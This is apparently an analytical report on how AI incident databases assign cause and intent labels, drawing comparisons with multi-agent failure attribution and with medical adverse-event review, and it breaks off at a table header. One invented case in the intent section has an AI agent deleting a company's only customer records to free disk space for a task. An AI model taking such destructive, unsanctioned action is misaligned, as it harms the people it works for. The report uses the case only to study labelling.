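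Annotators following two clear rules can blame different agents for the same failure. Chen and colleagues describe a run in which one agent invents a fact and a second, fact-checking agent misses it. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. Annotators could agree perfectly under either rule, but the choice of rule would determine whether someone reading a summary of their labels tried to make the first agent more accurate or to improve the checker.

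### From agent logs to public incidents

These experiments suggest that thin news coverage doesn't explain all disagreement about incidents. The annotators had far more evidence than a journalist usually obtains, and they usually knew what a successful run would have looked like, but they still often disagreed about where the failure began. Missing evidence also played some part. The Who&When logs contain what the agents produced but not everything they received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably.

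The percentages themselves cannot be applied to the MIT labels. Every candidate in these logs is an AI agent, so the annotators never had to choose between a machine and a person. Two annotators who blamed different steps would usually both have chosen "AI" in the MIT taxonomy. They were also choosing among dozens or hundreds of steps, compared with three options in the taxonomy. The LongRCA judgment about the responsible role is the closest counterpart to the entity label, and the students agreed on it about two-thirds of the time. This comparison is still loose, because the roles belong to software with defined tasks, while the people behind an incident seldom have such clearly divided duties.

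A language model assigns the tracker's labels, so findings about automated attribution bear on it more directly. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a failed web search in which an earlier agent made the search too narrow, but existing methods often blame the last agent, which reported finding nothing. In one of three agent systems that Chen and colleagues studied, automated attribution found the correct step for 52% of errors late in a run but only 8% of early ones. Accuracy was fairly even in the other two. If the tracker's model had the same trouble with early errors, it would tend to label incidents by the chatbot's last reply and overlook the company's earlier decisions, which would raise the totals for both "AI" and "post-deployment".

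Random mistakes in labels partly cancel out when researchers add up the labels. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that automated methods were poor at explaining single runs but correctly identified which agent was most often at fault. A consistent preference for late causes would not cancel out.

The table applies the experimenters' rules to Moffatt's case, and the cause identified depends heavily on which rule is used. It also includes a rule from *DCFA* (2026), which selects the step whose correction would undo the failure or, if no single correction is enough, the step whose correction would reduce it most.

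| Rule | Cause selected in the Air Canada case | Entity label |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error (Who&When) | The chatbot's wrong answer, unless launching the chatbot was itself an error | AI or human |
| Last missed chance to recover (Chen and colleagues) | The airline's refusal of a refund | Human |
| Blame an instruction if it already contains the error (LongRCA Bench) | Faulty text supplied by staff, if there was any; otherwise the chatbot's answer | Human or AI |
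| Correction that helps most (*DCFA*) | A tie, since a correct answer or a refund would each have prevented the loss | Undecided |

The LongRCA rule about instructions is probably the easiest to transfer, because many incidents involve a person telling an AI system what to do. In the Grok case, two coders who knew about the changed system prompt should both choose "human" under this rule. Applying the rule to Moffatt requires a fact that the news reports do not contain.

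Taking the earliest error is harder in a public incident than in an agent log, which has a first step where the search must stop. The chatbot's answer followed the airline's decision to use a chatbot, which followed the choices of whoever built it. People make every AI system, so a coder who keeps looking for an earlier cause will always reach a human. The database's rules could start the search at the system's release, but then coders would classify every incident as post-deployment.

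Coders could avoid some of these choices by recording more than one cause, or by dating the cause and the harm separately. The annotators in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used separate dating for failed computer tasks, marking both the step where the problem began and the first step where it became visible. For GPT-4o's flattery, the cause would be "pre-deployment" and the harm "post-deployment", and the two coders who disagreed over a single timing label could accept both entries.

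## How medical reviewers judge the causes of patient harm

Doctors who review patient harm usually answer a narrower question than coders who assign the MIT entity label. When a patient gets worse in hospital, the reviewer judges whether medical care contributed to the harm or the illness alone explains it, and doesn't have to pick a main cause from an open list. Researchers call harm that results from care an adverse event, and since the 1980s they have been testing how consistently doctors recognise it.

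### Two-stage chart review

Most of these tests follow the method of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, described in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991). Nurses and records analysts first screened 30,195 records of patients discharged from 51 New York hospitals in 1984 and flagged the 7,817 that had warning signs.

Two physicians then read each flagged record independently. They rated their confidence that medical care had caused an injury serious enough to prolong the hospital stay or leave the patient disabled at discharge. If they saw more than minimal evidence of this, they also judged whether the care was negligent, meaning it fell below the standard expected of physicians in their community. A supervising physician settled disagreements about whether an adverse event had occurred.

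Later studies have kept the six-point confidence scale. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, give its levels:

| Score | Evidence that care caused the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Slight |
| 3 | Less than 50–50, but a close call |
| 4 | More than 50–50, but a close call |
| 5 | Strong |
| 6 | Virtually certain |

Brennan and colleagues counted a case as an adverse event if the average score was at least 4. They estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7% of hospital stays and that negligence caused 27.6% of those events.

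Two examples show how the reviewers distinguished negligent from non-negligent harm. One patient had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The patient needed the examination and the doctors performed it properly, so the reviewers recorded an adverse event without negligence. In another case, a man with rectal bleeding had only a limited examination, and his doctor reassured him when the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers called this negligent because a proper examination might have found the cancer while it was still curable.

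In many later studies, reviewers judge whether the harm was preventable, either instead of or in addition to judging whether it was due to negligence. Two-stage review is still common. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* covers studies of 552,623 records from 932 hospitals, and nearly all of those studies used the Harvard screening criteria or a related set called the Global Trigger Tool.

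### Agreement on harm, negligence and preventability

To test reliability, Brennan and colleagues had a second team review all the flagged records from two of the hospitals, 318 in total.

| Judgment | Both teams said yes | Only one team said yes | Both teams said no | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | 35 | 34 | 249 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Negligence | 4 | 21 | 293 | 93% | 0.24 |

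Percent agreement is higher for negligence only because both teams rarely found negligence. At least one team found it in 25 records, but both teams found it in only 4 of those.

The totals were much closer than the individual judgments. One team found 48 adverse events and 13 cases of negligence, and the other found 56 and 16. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that their overall estimates are accurate. The similar totals suggest that another team would have produced similar estimates, but two teams with the same training could share the same errors.

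The reviewers disagreed partly about how strong the evidence of negligence was. When the researchers counted any evidence, however slight, kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.49.

Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, found a similar gap for preventability. A committee at a Dutch hospital reviewed the records of 50 patients who had died, then reviewed them again without access to its earlier conclusions. It found 25 adverse events in the first review and 28 in the second, with 22 in common (kappa 0.64). Agreement on preventability was lower (kappa 0.32). Of the 23 events compared for preventability, the committee judged 17 potentially preventable in the first review and 11 in the second.

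In each meeting, one specialist studied the record and presented the case to the others. Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same specialist presented the case both times, but 0.03 when a different specialist presented it the second time. These groups were tiny, and the 95% interval for the lower figure reaches 0.55, but the result suggests that a committee's verdict can depend heavily on who summarises the evidence. AI incident coders could have the same problem if they rely on a database's description instead of the original reports.

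Klein and colleagues blame the disagreement on the lack of a clear definition of "preventable". The committee treated an event as preventable if "certain measures" could have prevented it. With hindsight, a reviewer can nearly always think of a measure that would have helped, so reviewers really disagree about which measures doctors should have been expected to take.

For each event it judged preventable, the committee also chose a cause from a standard list, which is closer to what AI incident coders do. It judged nine events preventable both times, and chose the same cause both times for seven of them. Kappa was 0.5, but with so few events, its 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.

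Reviewers sometimes agree more on whether an adverse event was preventable than on whether one occurred. *The incidence, root-causes, and outcomes of adverse events in surgical units*, a study of Dutch hospitals, reports a kappa of 0.25 for adverse events and 0.40 for preventability. Reviewers usually judge preventability only after deciding that an adverse event occurred, so the two figures describe different sets of cases.

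Reviewers still disagree when they have training and written instructions. Reviewers in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large English study, had training, a standard form and access to expert advice, but their reliability was only moderate. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, reviewers initially agreed on 30 of 35 records (kappa 0.59), and agreed on the other five only after discussing them.

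### Doctors with different thresholds

*Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) compares 7,533 pairs of independent reviews by 127 physicians in New York State. In 971 cases, the two reviewers disagreed sharply about whether an adverse event had occurred, while in 757 both found one. Agreement was highest for wound infections and lowest for harm from a missed diagnosis or a lack of treatment.

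That difference probably matters for AI incidents too. A chatbot's false statement is easy to identify, like an infected wound. A company's failure to test the chatbot is more like a missed diagnosis, because the coder has to decide what the company should have done and what would have happened if it had.

Individual physicians also differed in how readily they blamed medical care. Even after the researchers adjusted for the mix of records, physicians ranged from finding at least slight evidence of an adverse event in 9.9% of cases to finding it in 43.7%.

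Forster and colleagues removed any remaining difference in the cases by giving 30 physicians the same 319 summaries. Each summary described a patient who developed a new problem, or whose existing problem worsened, after leaving hospital. The strictest physician attributed 22 of these outcomes (7%) to medical care, and the most lenient attributed 218 (68%). The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, and the lowest was −0.07.

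The physicians' country, experience and history of lawsuits did not explain their ratings, although a sample of 30 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

Different thresholds alone can cause very low agreement. Suppose the strictest and most lenient physicians had ranked all 319 cases in the same order, from most to least suspicious. If the strictest had counted only the top 22 as adverse events and the most lenient had counted the top 218, they would have agreed on 39% of cases, and kappa would have been 0.07. Two AI incident coders could likewise agree about which cases involve the most human responsibility but disagree about how much is enough to choose "human".

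Whole projects can have different thresholds too. *A Comparison of Iatrogenic Injury Studies in Australia and the USA II* (Runciman, Webb and colleagues, 2000) compares an Australian study with one from Utah and Colorado. The Australian study found about three times as many adverse events, even after the researchers allowed for differences in method.

| Outcome | Australia, share of admissions | Utah and Colorado, share of admissions |
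|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Major disability | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Minor disability | 8.4% | 1.3% |

Australian hospitals looked far more dangerous when all adverse events were counted, but almost all of the gap came from less serious harm, and the two countries had similar rates of death and major disability. Runciman and colleagues think the American reviewers were less likely to record certain kinds of problems, and that hospitals in the two countries admitted and discharged patients at different points. They found no clear evidence that care was worse in Australia.

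### How the counting rule changes the rate

A study with several reviewers needs a rule for turning their ratings into one label, and the choice of rule can change the result enormously. These are the possible counts for the 319 cases that Forster and colleagues used:

| Rule | Cases counted as adverse events |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 30 physicians says yes | 312 (98%) |
| One physician decides each case | 127 on average (40%) |
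| A majority says yes | 111 (35%) |
| All 30 say yes | 0 |

Even with two reviewers, the number who must agree affects how many records are counted as containing an adverse event. In the Harvard reliability test, at least one of the two teams found an adverse event in 69 of the 318 records, but both teams agreed that there was one in only 35.

Researchers also choose how confident a reviewer has to be about causation. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* found that two studies counted a causation score of 2 or more as positive, while four studies required a score of at least 4. On the scale that Forster and colleagues used, 2 means slight evidence of causation and 4 means causation is more likely than not.

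In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine used chart reviews to estimate that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report* describes a later test in which Eric Thomas and colleagues had physicians review 500 records from Utah and Colorado. The researchers counted fewer errors when they used three reviewers instead of one and required them to be highly confident. They concluded that the true number of deaths could be from 50% lower to 30% higher than the Institute's estimate.

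Forster and colleagues tried to estimate the true rate of adverse events with latent class analysis, a statistical method used when the right answers are unknown. The method assumes that each case either is or is not an adverse event, and that reviewers make their errors independently. It then calculates the rate of adverse events and the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement. They estimated that about 46% of the cases were adverse events, and that an average physician recognised 64% of these and correctly rejected 83% of the other cases.

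If three average physicians all say yes, the probability of an adverse event under the model is above 95%. The probability is above 99% even when only 14 of 30 physicians say yes, because the model predicts about 19 yes votes for a real adverse event and about 5 for any other case, and 14 is closer to 19.

This inference is reasonable if most of the error comes from physicians independently missing things. But if 14 physicians all made the same mistake, perhaps because a summary emphasised the wrong detail, the model would treat it as strong evidence.

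### Preventable deaths and the problem of rare labels

Reviewers can easily overcount a rare category. Suppose 20 of 1,000 deaths were preventable. A reviewer who recognises 80% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the other deaths will report 16 real cases and 49 false ones. That total of 65 is more than three times the true number, and about three-quarters of the flagged deaths were not preventable.

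Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had reviewers judge whether 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals were preventable. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reports that the reviewers considered 22.7% of the deaths at least possibly preventable, and 6% probably or definitely preventable. The researchers estimated that 5,000 to 15,000 preventable deaths occur nationwide each year, far fewer than the Institute of Medicine had estimated.

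*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed these deaths along with 191 from British hospitals. It found that real differences between the deaths accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings in the American data and 27% in the British data. The rest came from some reviewers being stricter than others and from inconsistent ratings of the same case.

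Reviewers originally rated the death as probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of reviews in each country. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the estimated effect of inconsistent reviewers, the share of such deaths was below 1%.

This adjustment corrects for false alarms, but it can also discount good judgments because it estimates what an average reviewer would conclude about each death. If one specialist noticed a fatal mistake that the others had missed, the adjustment would treat that rating largely as noise. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that reviewers' percentages are real probabilities, and they argue against using them to count casualties. They would prefer reviewers to rate how good the care was.

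A critique in APSF (2001), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, suggests that many physicians had come to resent the published figures on medical error, so the reviewers in the study of veterans' hospitals may have wanted to show that things weren't so bad. It also points out that the study's 6% figure is close to the 8% from the Harvard study. But two studies can report similar percentages even if their reviewers would disagree about individual deaths, as the Harvard study's reliability test shows.

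Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths at a Canadian hospital from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). The reliability of a single rating was only 0.14. One reason is that 80% of all ratings were exactly 0, which left little variation between deaths.

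Their latent class analysis classed 8.4% of deaths as "possibly preventable", but estimated that a single reviewer would recognise only a quarter of these. Only 4 of the 480 deaths met a stricter test, in which at least half the reviewers thought better hospital care could have helped and that the patient would probably have been alive three months later. As in other studies of this kind, the reviewers had no autopsy results, which might have changed some of their conclusions.

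The pre-deployment label for AI incidents is rare enough to have the same problem. If 1% of incidents were pre-deployment and a coder wrongly gave that label to 1% of the others, about half of the coder's pre-deployment labels would be wrong, even if the coder missed no true cases.

### Scoring drug reactions

Doctors who suspect that a drug harmed a patient face a similar question, since the illness or another drug could have caused the same symptoms. The simplest method is unaided expert judgment, in which a doctor weighs all the facts and chooses a category such as "probable" or "possible".

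The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala (WHO-UMC) gives doctors criteria for each category. A reaction is "certain" only if the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain it, and the patient improves plausibly after stopping the drug. The reaction should also be a recognised effect or a specific medical condition, and it should return when the patient takes the drug again, if that test is necessary. A "possible" reaction has reasonable timing but could have another explanation. The remaining categories are "probable", "unlikely", "unclassified" for cases that need more data, and "unassessable" for cases with inadequate data that nobody can complete.

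These categories separate mixed causes from unclear ones, which the MIT taxonomy groups together under "Other". Reviewers rate a case "possible" if it has two plausible explanations and "unassessable" if it has almost no information.

The WHO-UMC categories still leave doctors to decide how well a case meets the criteria. In 1981 the pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues replaced much of this judgment with a scored questionnaire. A reviewer answers ten questions, scores any unknown answer as 0, and adds up the points. In the invented example below, a patient starts to itch two days after beginning an antibiotic and stops itching after coming off it.

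| Question | Yes | No | Itching example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier reports establish that the drug can cause this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes: +2 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes: +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried: 0 |
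| Could another cause have produced it alone? | −1 | +2 | No: +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried: 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic amount of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Not tested: 0 |
| Did its severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Unknown: 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | No: 0 |
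| **Total** | | | **6** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The itching scores 6, so it is a "probable" reaction to the antibiotic. If a second reviewer thought a new soap could have caused it, the score on the fifth question would change from +2 to −1. The total would fall to 3, making the reaction only "possible".

Naranjo and colleagues tested the score with two physicians and four pharmacists, who assessed 63 suspected reactions. Without the score, pairs of raters chose the same category in 38% to 63% of cases, with kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. Six weeks later, the same raters used the score on the same cases. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86. The researchers changed the order of the cases, but some of the improvement may have come from the raters' familiarity with them.

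A checklist can lead reviewers to agree on a wrong answer, for example when the patient's chart doesn't mention the soap that caused the harm. The points given for each answer are also a convention, and different weights could put the same answers in a different category.

The scale produces some agreement by limiting the possible answers. If nobody gave the patient the drug again, tried a placebo, measured the drug in the body or varied the dose, and the patient had no earlier reaction, the highest possible total is 7. That is too low for "definite", so reviewers of such a case cannot disagree about whether it is "probable" or "definite". This caution is sensible when the evidence is weak, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence that reviewers can recognise a cause.

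A structured method can also produce much more consistent judgments within one team than between teams. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, one team reviewed the records of 25 patients twice, a year apart. Kappa for whether an adverse drug event had occurred was 0.74 between that team's two reviews, but only 0.24 between different teams. A team can develop its own consistent habits, which won't show up when the same people repeat a review.

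### When reviewers know how badly the case ended

People tend to judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly, even if it was reasonable at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) had participants evaluate medical decisions and gambles, and told them they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Participants rated the same thinking as better when the outcome was good. Those asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said no, but the outcomes still did.

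Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether experts have the same bias. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of 21 cases of patient harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other.

The outcome had a large effect on how the anaesthetists rated the care. The share of "appropriate care" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The account of what the doctors did stayed the same, so differences in the care cannot explain these changes.

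This experiment is better evidence of bias than real patients' records. Brennan and colleagues found negligence in 51% of deaths from adverse events but only 22% of injuries that healed within a month. Worse care may cause worse injuries, but reviewers may also have been quicker to see negligence when the patient died. The Harvard data cannot separate these explanations.

Knowing the outcome can also change how experts interpret the evidence itself. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, radiologists who know what happened to a patient read chest X-rays differently from those who do not. The website recommends hiding the outcome from people who classify diagnostic mistakes.

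Hiding the harm from coders would be difficult for AI incidents, since news articles usually begin with it. AI incident databases also contain only cases in which harm occurred or nearly occurred, so coders never see the same behaviour in cases where nothing went wrong. Kobewka and colleagues note the same weakness in their own study, where reviewers knew that every patient had died and may therefore have been too ready to conclude that an error caused the death.

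The severity of harm has a less predictable effect on causal labels than on ratings of care. The anaesthetists judged whether care was good enough, while a coder assigning the entity label only has to identify who or what caused the harm. But a coder may look harder for a culpable person when someone has died than when someone has lost a few hundred dollars. Researchers could test this by adapting Caplan and colleagues' experiment. They could give two groups of coders the same account of a chatbot's wrong advice, tell one group that the customer lost $50 and the other that the customer lost a house, and compare the entity labels.

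### How far the comparison carries over to AI incidents

Medical reviewers, like hospital coders, have fuller records than AI incident coders. They also have the advantage of shared professional training, and they know from experience how a disease usually progresses without treatment errors. AI incident coders seldom have comparable knowledge for judging what would have happened without a particular AI system.

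The medical question is also simpler, because a doctor who decides that both the illness and the treatment contributed can still record an adverse event. A coder assigning the MIT entity label has to choose between contributing causes.

AI incidents can be easier to judge than patient harm, though, because there may be no existing illness to consider as another cause. A seriously ill patient might have died even with perfect care, and reviewers have to estimate how likely that was. Coders don't have to make a similar estimate for Jake Moffatt, the Air Canada passenger who overpaid for a flight. They may therefore agree more often that an AI system contributed to harm than doctors agree that medical care did, even if they disagree about whether the system was the main cause.

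The questions in the Naranjo score could also be easier to answer for software. Doctors often have ethical reasons not to give a patient a suspected drug again, but an engineer who still has the version of a system involved in an incident can repeat the same input many times, then change the instructions or remove an update to see whether the fault disappears. This test could show whether an update caused a chatbot's behaviour, but not whether that behaviour caused a person's loss.

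AI incident databases could borrow the six-point scale more easily. In the Air Canada case, coders could give one score for the strength of the evidence that the chatbot's behaviour contributed to the loss, and another for the evidence that the airline's decisions did. A coder who now chooses "AI" and one who chooses "human" might both give high scores to both causes. Other coders might differ by several points on the same cause, which would show that they disagree about the evidence. The database could publish these scores alongside the final label so researchers could see how its totals change with the threshold.

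## Deciding whether the harm was intended

Unlike a doctor recording an adverse event, a coder using the MIT taxonomy has to decide whether the harm was intended, which the taxonomy defines as an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The MIT pilot does not report agreement on intent separately, but coders could disagree in several ways about how to apply this definition.

### What the definition leaves open

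Expecting an outcome is different from wanting it. A dentist who pulls a tooth expects the patient to be sore, but soreness isn't the purpose of the treatment. The MIT definition mentions only expectation, which would make foreseen side effects intentional. The label suggests a narrower meaning, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's June 2026 update describes the question only as whether the harm was intentional. A coder who uses the ordinary meaning of "intentional" could leave out side effects that a coder who uses the definition would include.

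The definition also doesn't specify whose goal or whose expectation counts. Slattery and colleagues refer to the outcome of "an entity pursuing a goal", but don't require that entity to be the one the coder has named as the cause.

The examples don't help with the difficult cases. Harm is intentional if someone programmed an AI system to deceive people or show bias, and unintentional if the system inadvertently became biased because of incomplete training data. In the first example somebody wanted the bias, and in the second nobody seems to have known about it, but no example covers a system that somebody released despite knowing it was biased.

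These gaps mattered less for written risks, because coders could choose "Other". They did so for 30% of risks, and coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The classifier assigned "Other" to only 12 of the 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, about 1%.

Three invented cases show where careful coders could disagree.

### A deepfake fraud

A criminal clones a finance director's voice and phones an employee, who transfers $200,000. The criminal wants the money and expects the company to lose it, so nearly every coder should choose "intentional".

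Even here, the entity label could lead a coder to classify the harm as unintentional. A coder who chose "AI" because a voice generator produced the false audio might then consider what the generator's maker was trying to do. The maker wanted to sell a dubbing tool and didn't expect this fraud.

The classifier often combines an AI cause with intentional harm. It labelled 416 of the 988 incidents intentional, but across all 988 it attributed only 281 to a human and 8 to "Other", so at least 127 must be labelled both "AI" and "intentional". In some of these, a person may have intended the harm and the classifier may have treated the person's tool as the cause. In others, the AI system's own behaviour may have looked purposeful. The totals don't show how many incidents are of each kind.

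The fraud case becomes much harder to classify if a comedian clones the director's voice for a joke, and an employee takes it seriously and transfers the money to a stranger. The comedian made the recording deliberately but didn't expect anyone to lose money, so the loss is unintentional under the definition. But a coder who thinks of voice cloning as a kind of deliberate misuse could easily choose "intentional".

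### A hiring tool whose maker had been warned

A software company builds a tool that ranks job applications. Before release, a tester reports that it ranks women below equally qualified men. The company releases the tool on schedule, and employers who use it reject hundreds of women.

One coder chooses "intentional" because the company knew what would happen. Another chooses "unintentional" because the company's goal was to sell software, and ranking women lower didn't help it do that. The second coder can also point out that the bias came from incomplete training data, as in Slattery and colleagues' example of an unintentional risk.

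The first coder's reading fits the wording of the definition better, since the definition depends on what someone expected. But the definition doesn't specify how likely the harm had to seem. If the tester had written that the tool might disadvantage some women, one coder could treat this as an expectation of harm and another as the kind of caution that testers write about most products.

It is also unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. The tester knew about the problem, but the manager who approved the release may not have read the report, and the employers who bought the tool had no warning. A coder who regards the employers as the cause has good reason to call the same rejections unintentional.

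Whether the harm was expected can even change partway through an incident. If the warning arrived a month after the release and the company did nothing, only the rejections after the warning were expected. The database would probably record all the rejections as one incident with one intent label. Slattery and colleagues use "Other" for risks that may occur both intentionally and unintentionally, so a third coder could defend choosing "Other" too.

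Coders may not know about the warning, because internal warnings tend to become public through leaks and lawsuits, often long after the first news stories. Two coders who had read only the early coverage would probably agree on "unintentional" and both be wrong under the literal reading.

### An AI agent that deletes data

A user asks an AI agent to get a piece of software running. The disk is full, so the agent deletes a large folder to make room. The folder contained the only copy of a company's customer records.

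A coder who considers the agent's goal could choose "intentional", because the agent deleted the folder to finish its task. But the user wanted working software and didn't expect to lose any records, so a coder who considers the user's goal would choose "unintentional".

Two coders who both consider the agent's goal could still disagree about which event counts as the outcome. If the agent's log contains a note that a backup probably exists, the agent expected to delete the folder but not to destroy the records permanently. The permanent loss harmed the company, so it is the better outcome to judge, but a headline such as "AI agent deletes customer records" draws attention to the deletion.

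The taxonomy allows for software that expects an outcome, since 5% of the coded risks were classified as intentional, caused by AI and post-deployment. Some coders will doubt that software can expect anything, and they would have to judge the intent of the people involved instead. The others have to find out what the agent expected, and its written reasoning is imperfect evidence of that.

The deletion case also shows that disagreement about the entity can cause disagreement about intent. One coder records "AI, intentional" and the other "human, unintentional", although they agree on every fact. The two labels were also related among written risks. In the breakdown by Slattery and colleagues, about 60% of human-caused risks were intentional, compared with about 20% of AI-caused risks.

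Requiring coders to judge the intent of the entity they named would settle whose goal counts. It would also make the intent label depend more on the entity label, so coders who disagreed about the entity would often disagree about intent as well.

### Foreseen harm and moral judgment

Coders may agree on cases like the hiring tool less because of the definition than because people readily call harmful side effects intentional. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme knowing that it will also harm the environment. The chairman doesn't care about the environment. Most participants (82%) said that he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. The Many Labs 2 project repeated the experiment with thousands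 of participants and found the same pattern.

The maker of the hiring tool is in a position similar to the chairman's. If coders share this tendency, most of them will call the foreseen discrimination intentional, and part of their agreement will come from a shared moral reaction.

The reaction doesn't necessarily produce the wrong label. The chairman expected the side effect in both stories, so both the harm and the help are intentional under the MIT definition. Participants departed from that definition mainly when the side effect was good, and AI incident databases contain only harms and near misses. So when harm was clearly foreseen, ordinary intuition and the literal definition usually give the same label.

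The bias is more worrying when a warning was vague, because coders who disapprove of a company might assume that it expected more than it did, and several could make the same assumption. The experiments didn't test trained coders with a written definition, so they can't show how often this happens.

### Counts from two taxonomies

The first CSET taxonomy, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, was more specific about whose expectation counts. Annotators chose "deliberate or expected" if it was at least very probable that the system had behaved roughly as one or more of the people or organisations responsible for it expected. They chose "accident" if the harm came from the system behaving unexpectedly, and "unclear" if the evidence was contradictory or too thin. A separate field defines the responsible party as whoever had operational control over the system or its operators.

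The CSET question is about the system's behaviour, while the MIT question is about the outcome. If a recommendation system works as its owner expects but causes harm that nobody foresaw, the incident is "deliberate or expected" under the CSET wording and unintentional under the MIT wording. The three invented cases also get different classifications under the two wordings.

| Case | MIT definition | First CSET taxonomy |
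|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | Intentional, if the criminal's goal counts | Deliberate or expected, if the criminal counts as responsible for the system |
| Hiring tool | Intentional, if foreseen side effects count | Deliberate or expected, if the maker still controls the tool |
| Deleted records | Intentional from the agent's point of view, unintentional from the user's | Accident, if nobody responsible for the agent expected the deletion |

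The published totals are very different.

| | First CSET taxonomy | MIT labels on the database's page | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 988 | About 1,200 |
| Intentional, or "deliberate or expected" | 4% | 42% | 51% |
| Unintentional, or "accident" | 72% | 57% | Not listed |
| "Other", or "unclear" | 24% | 1% | Not listed |

The 51% comes from an earlier version of the tracker's overview page. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since changed the figure to "about half". The size of that set is an estimate, based on 426 incidents making up 35% of it.

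The two definitions could explain some of the gap, but the direction of their effect is hard to predict. The CSET wording is broader in that it covers harm nobody foresaw, as long as the system behaved as expected. But it is narrower in that it counts only the expectations of the people and organisations responsible for the system, which excludes an agent's own goal. The names of the options may also have influenced annotators. "Accident" is a natural word for a car crash or a wrongful arrest, even if the system behaved as its owner expected.

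Another likely cause is that the sets contain different kinds of cases. Decision support, autonomous driving and recommendation engines were the most common applications in the CSET set. On the tracker, the most common purpose is generating deepfake video, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, around half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Malicious actors account for 35% of the incidents used to calculate the 51% figure, and 57% of those from 2025.

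But fraud and other malicious use can't explain the whole gap. Even if all the malicious incidents were labeled intentional, they would account for only 35 of the 51 percentage points. The other 16 points must come from the remaining 65% of incidents, so at least about a quarter of the non-malicious incidents were labeled intentional. That is still about six times the CSET share.

The coding method could explain the rest of the gap. CSET's human annotators marked the intent of 24 incidents as unclear, while the MIT classifier hardly ever chose "Other". If all 24 were deliberate, CSET's share of deliberate incidents would rise from 4% to 28%, slightly above the quarter that remains on the tracker after removing malicious use.

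The totals alone don't show how much the definitions, the mix of cases and the treatment of unclear evidence each contribute to the difference. The mix of cases and the treatment of unclear evidence could together explain all of it, but only if every unclear CSET incident was deliberate, which is unlikely. The totals are equally compatible with a large contribution from the definitions.

The two sets of MIT labels also suggest that the labelling method affects the results. If the tracker's larger set consisted of the 988 incidents plus about 230 new ones, roughly nine in ten of the new incidents would have to be intentional to raise the share from 42% to 51%. Only about three in five could have involved malicious actors. Either most of the rest were also intentional, or the classifier labelled some of the older incidents differently the second time.

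The CSET and MIT projects drew on the same database, so researchers could compare their labels for the same incidents to remove the effect of differences in which incidents each project covered. They would need both people and a language model to apply each project's definition to those incidents to separate the effect of the definition from that of the labeling method.

### When hospital records don't state the intent

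Hospitals face the same question when they code injuries. The ICD includes external-cause codes, which record how an injury happened and whether it was an accident, self-harm or an assault. In the United States, coders follow the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). If the intent is unknown or unspecified, they must code it as accidental. They may use "undetermined" only if the record states that the intent cannot be determined.

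This default makes coders agree on every chart that doesn't mention intent, whether or not the code is right. It also means that "accident" includes both patients whose injuries were known to be accidental and patients whose charts don't mention intent.

For *Assessment of the Accuracy of Firearm Injury Intent Coding* (2022), Miller, Azrael and colleagues read the medical records of 1,227 patients with gunshot wounds at three US hospitals. They used a detailed manual to decide the intent of each shooting, then compared their decision with the hospital's code.

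| Intent according to the researchers | Patients | Hospital code gave the same intent | Hospital code said accident |
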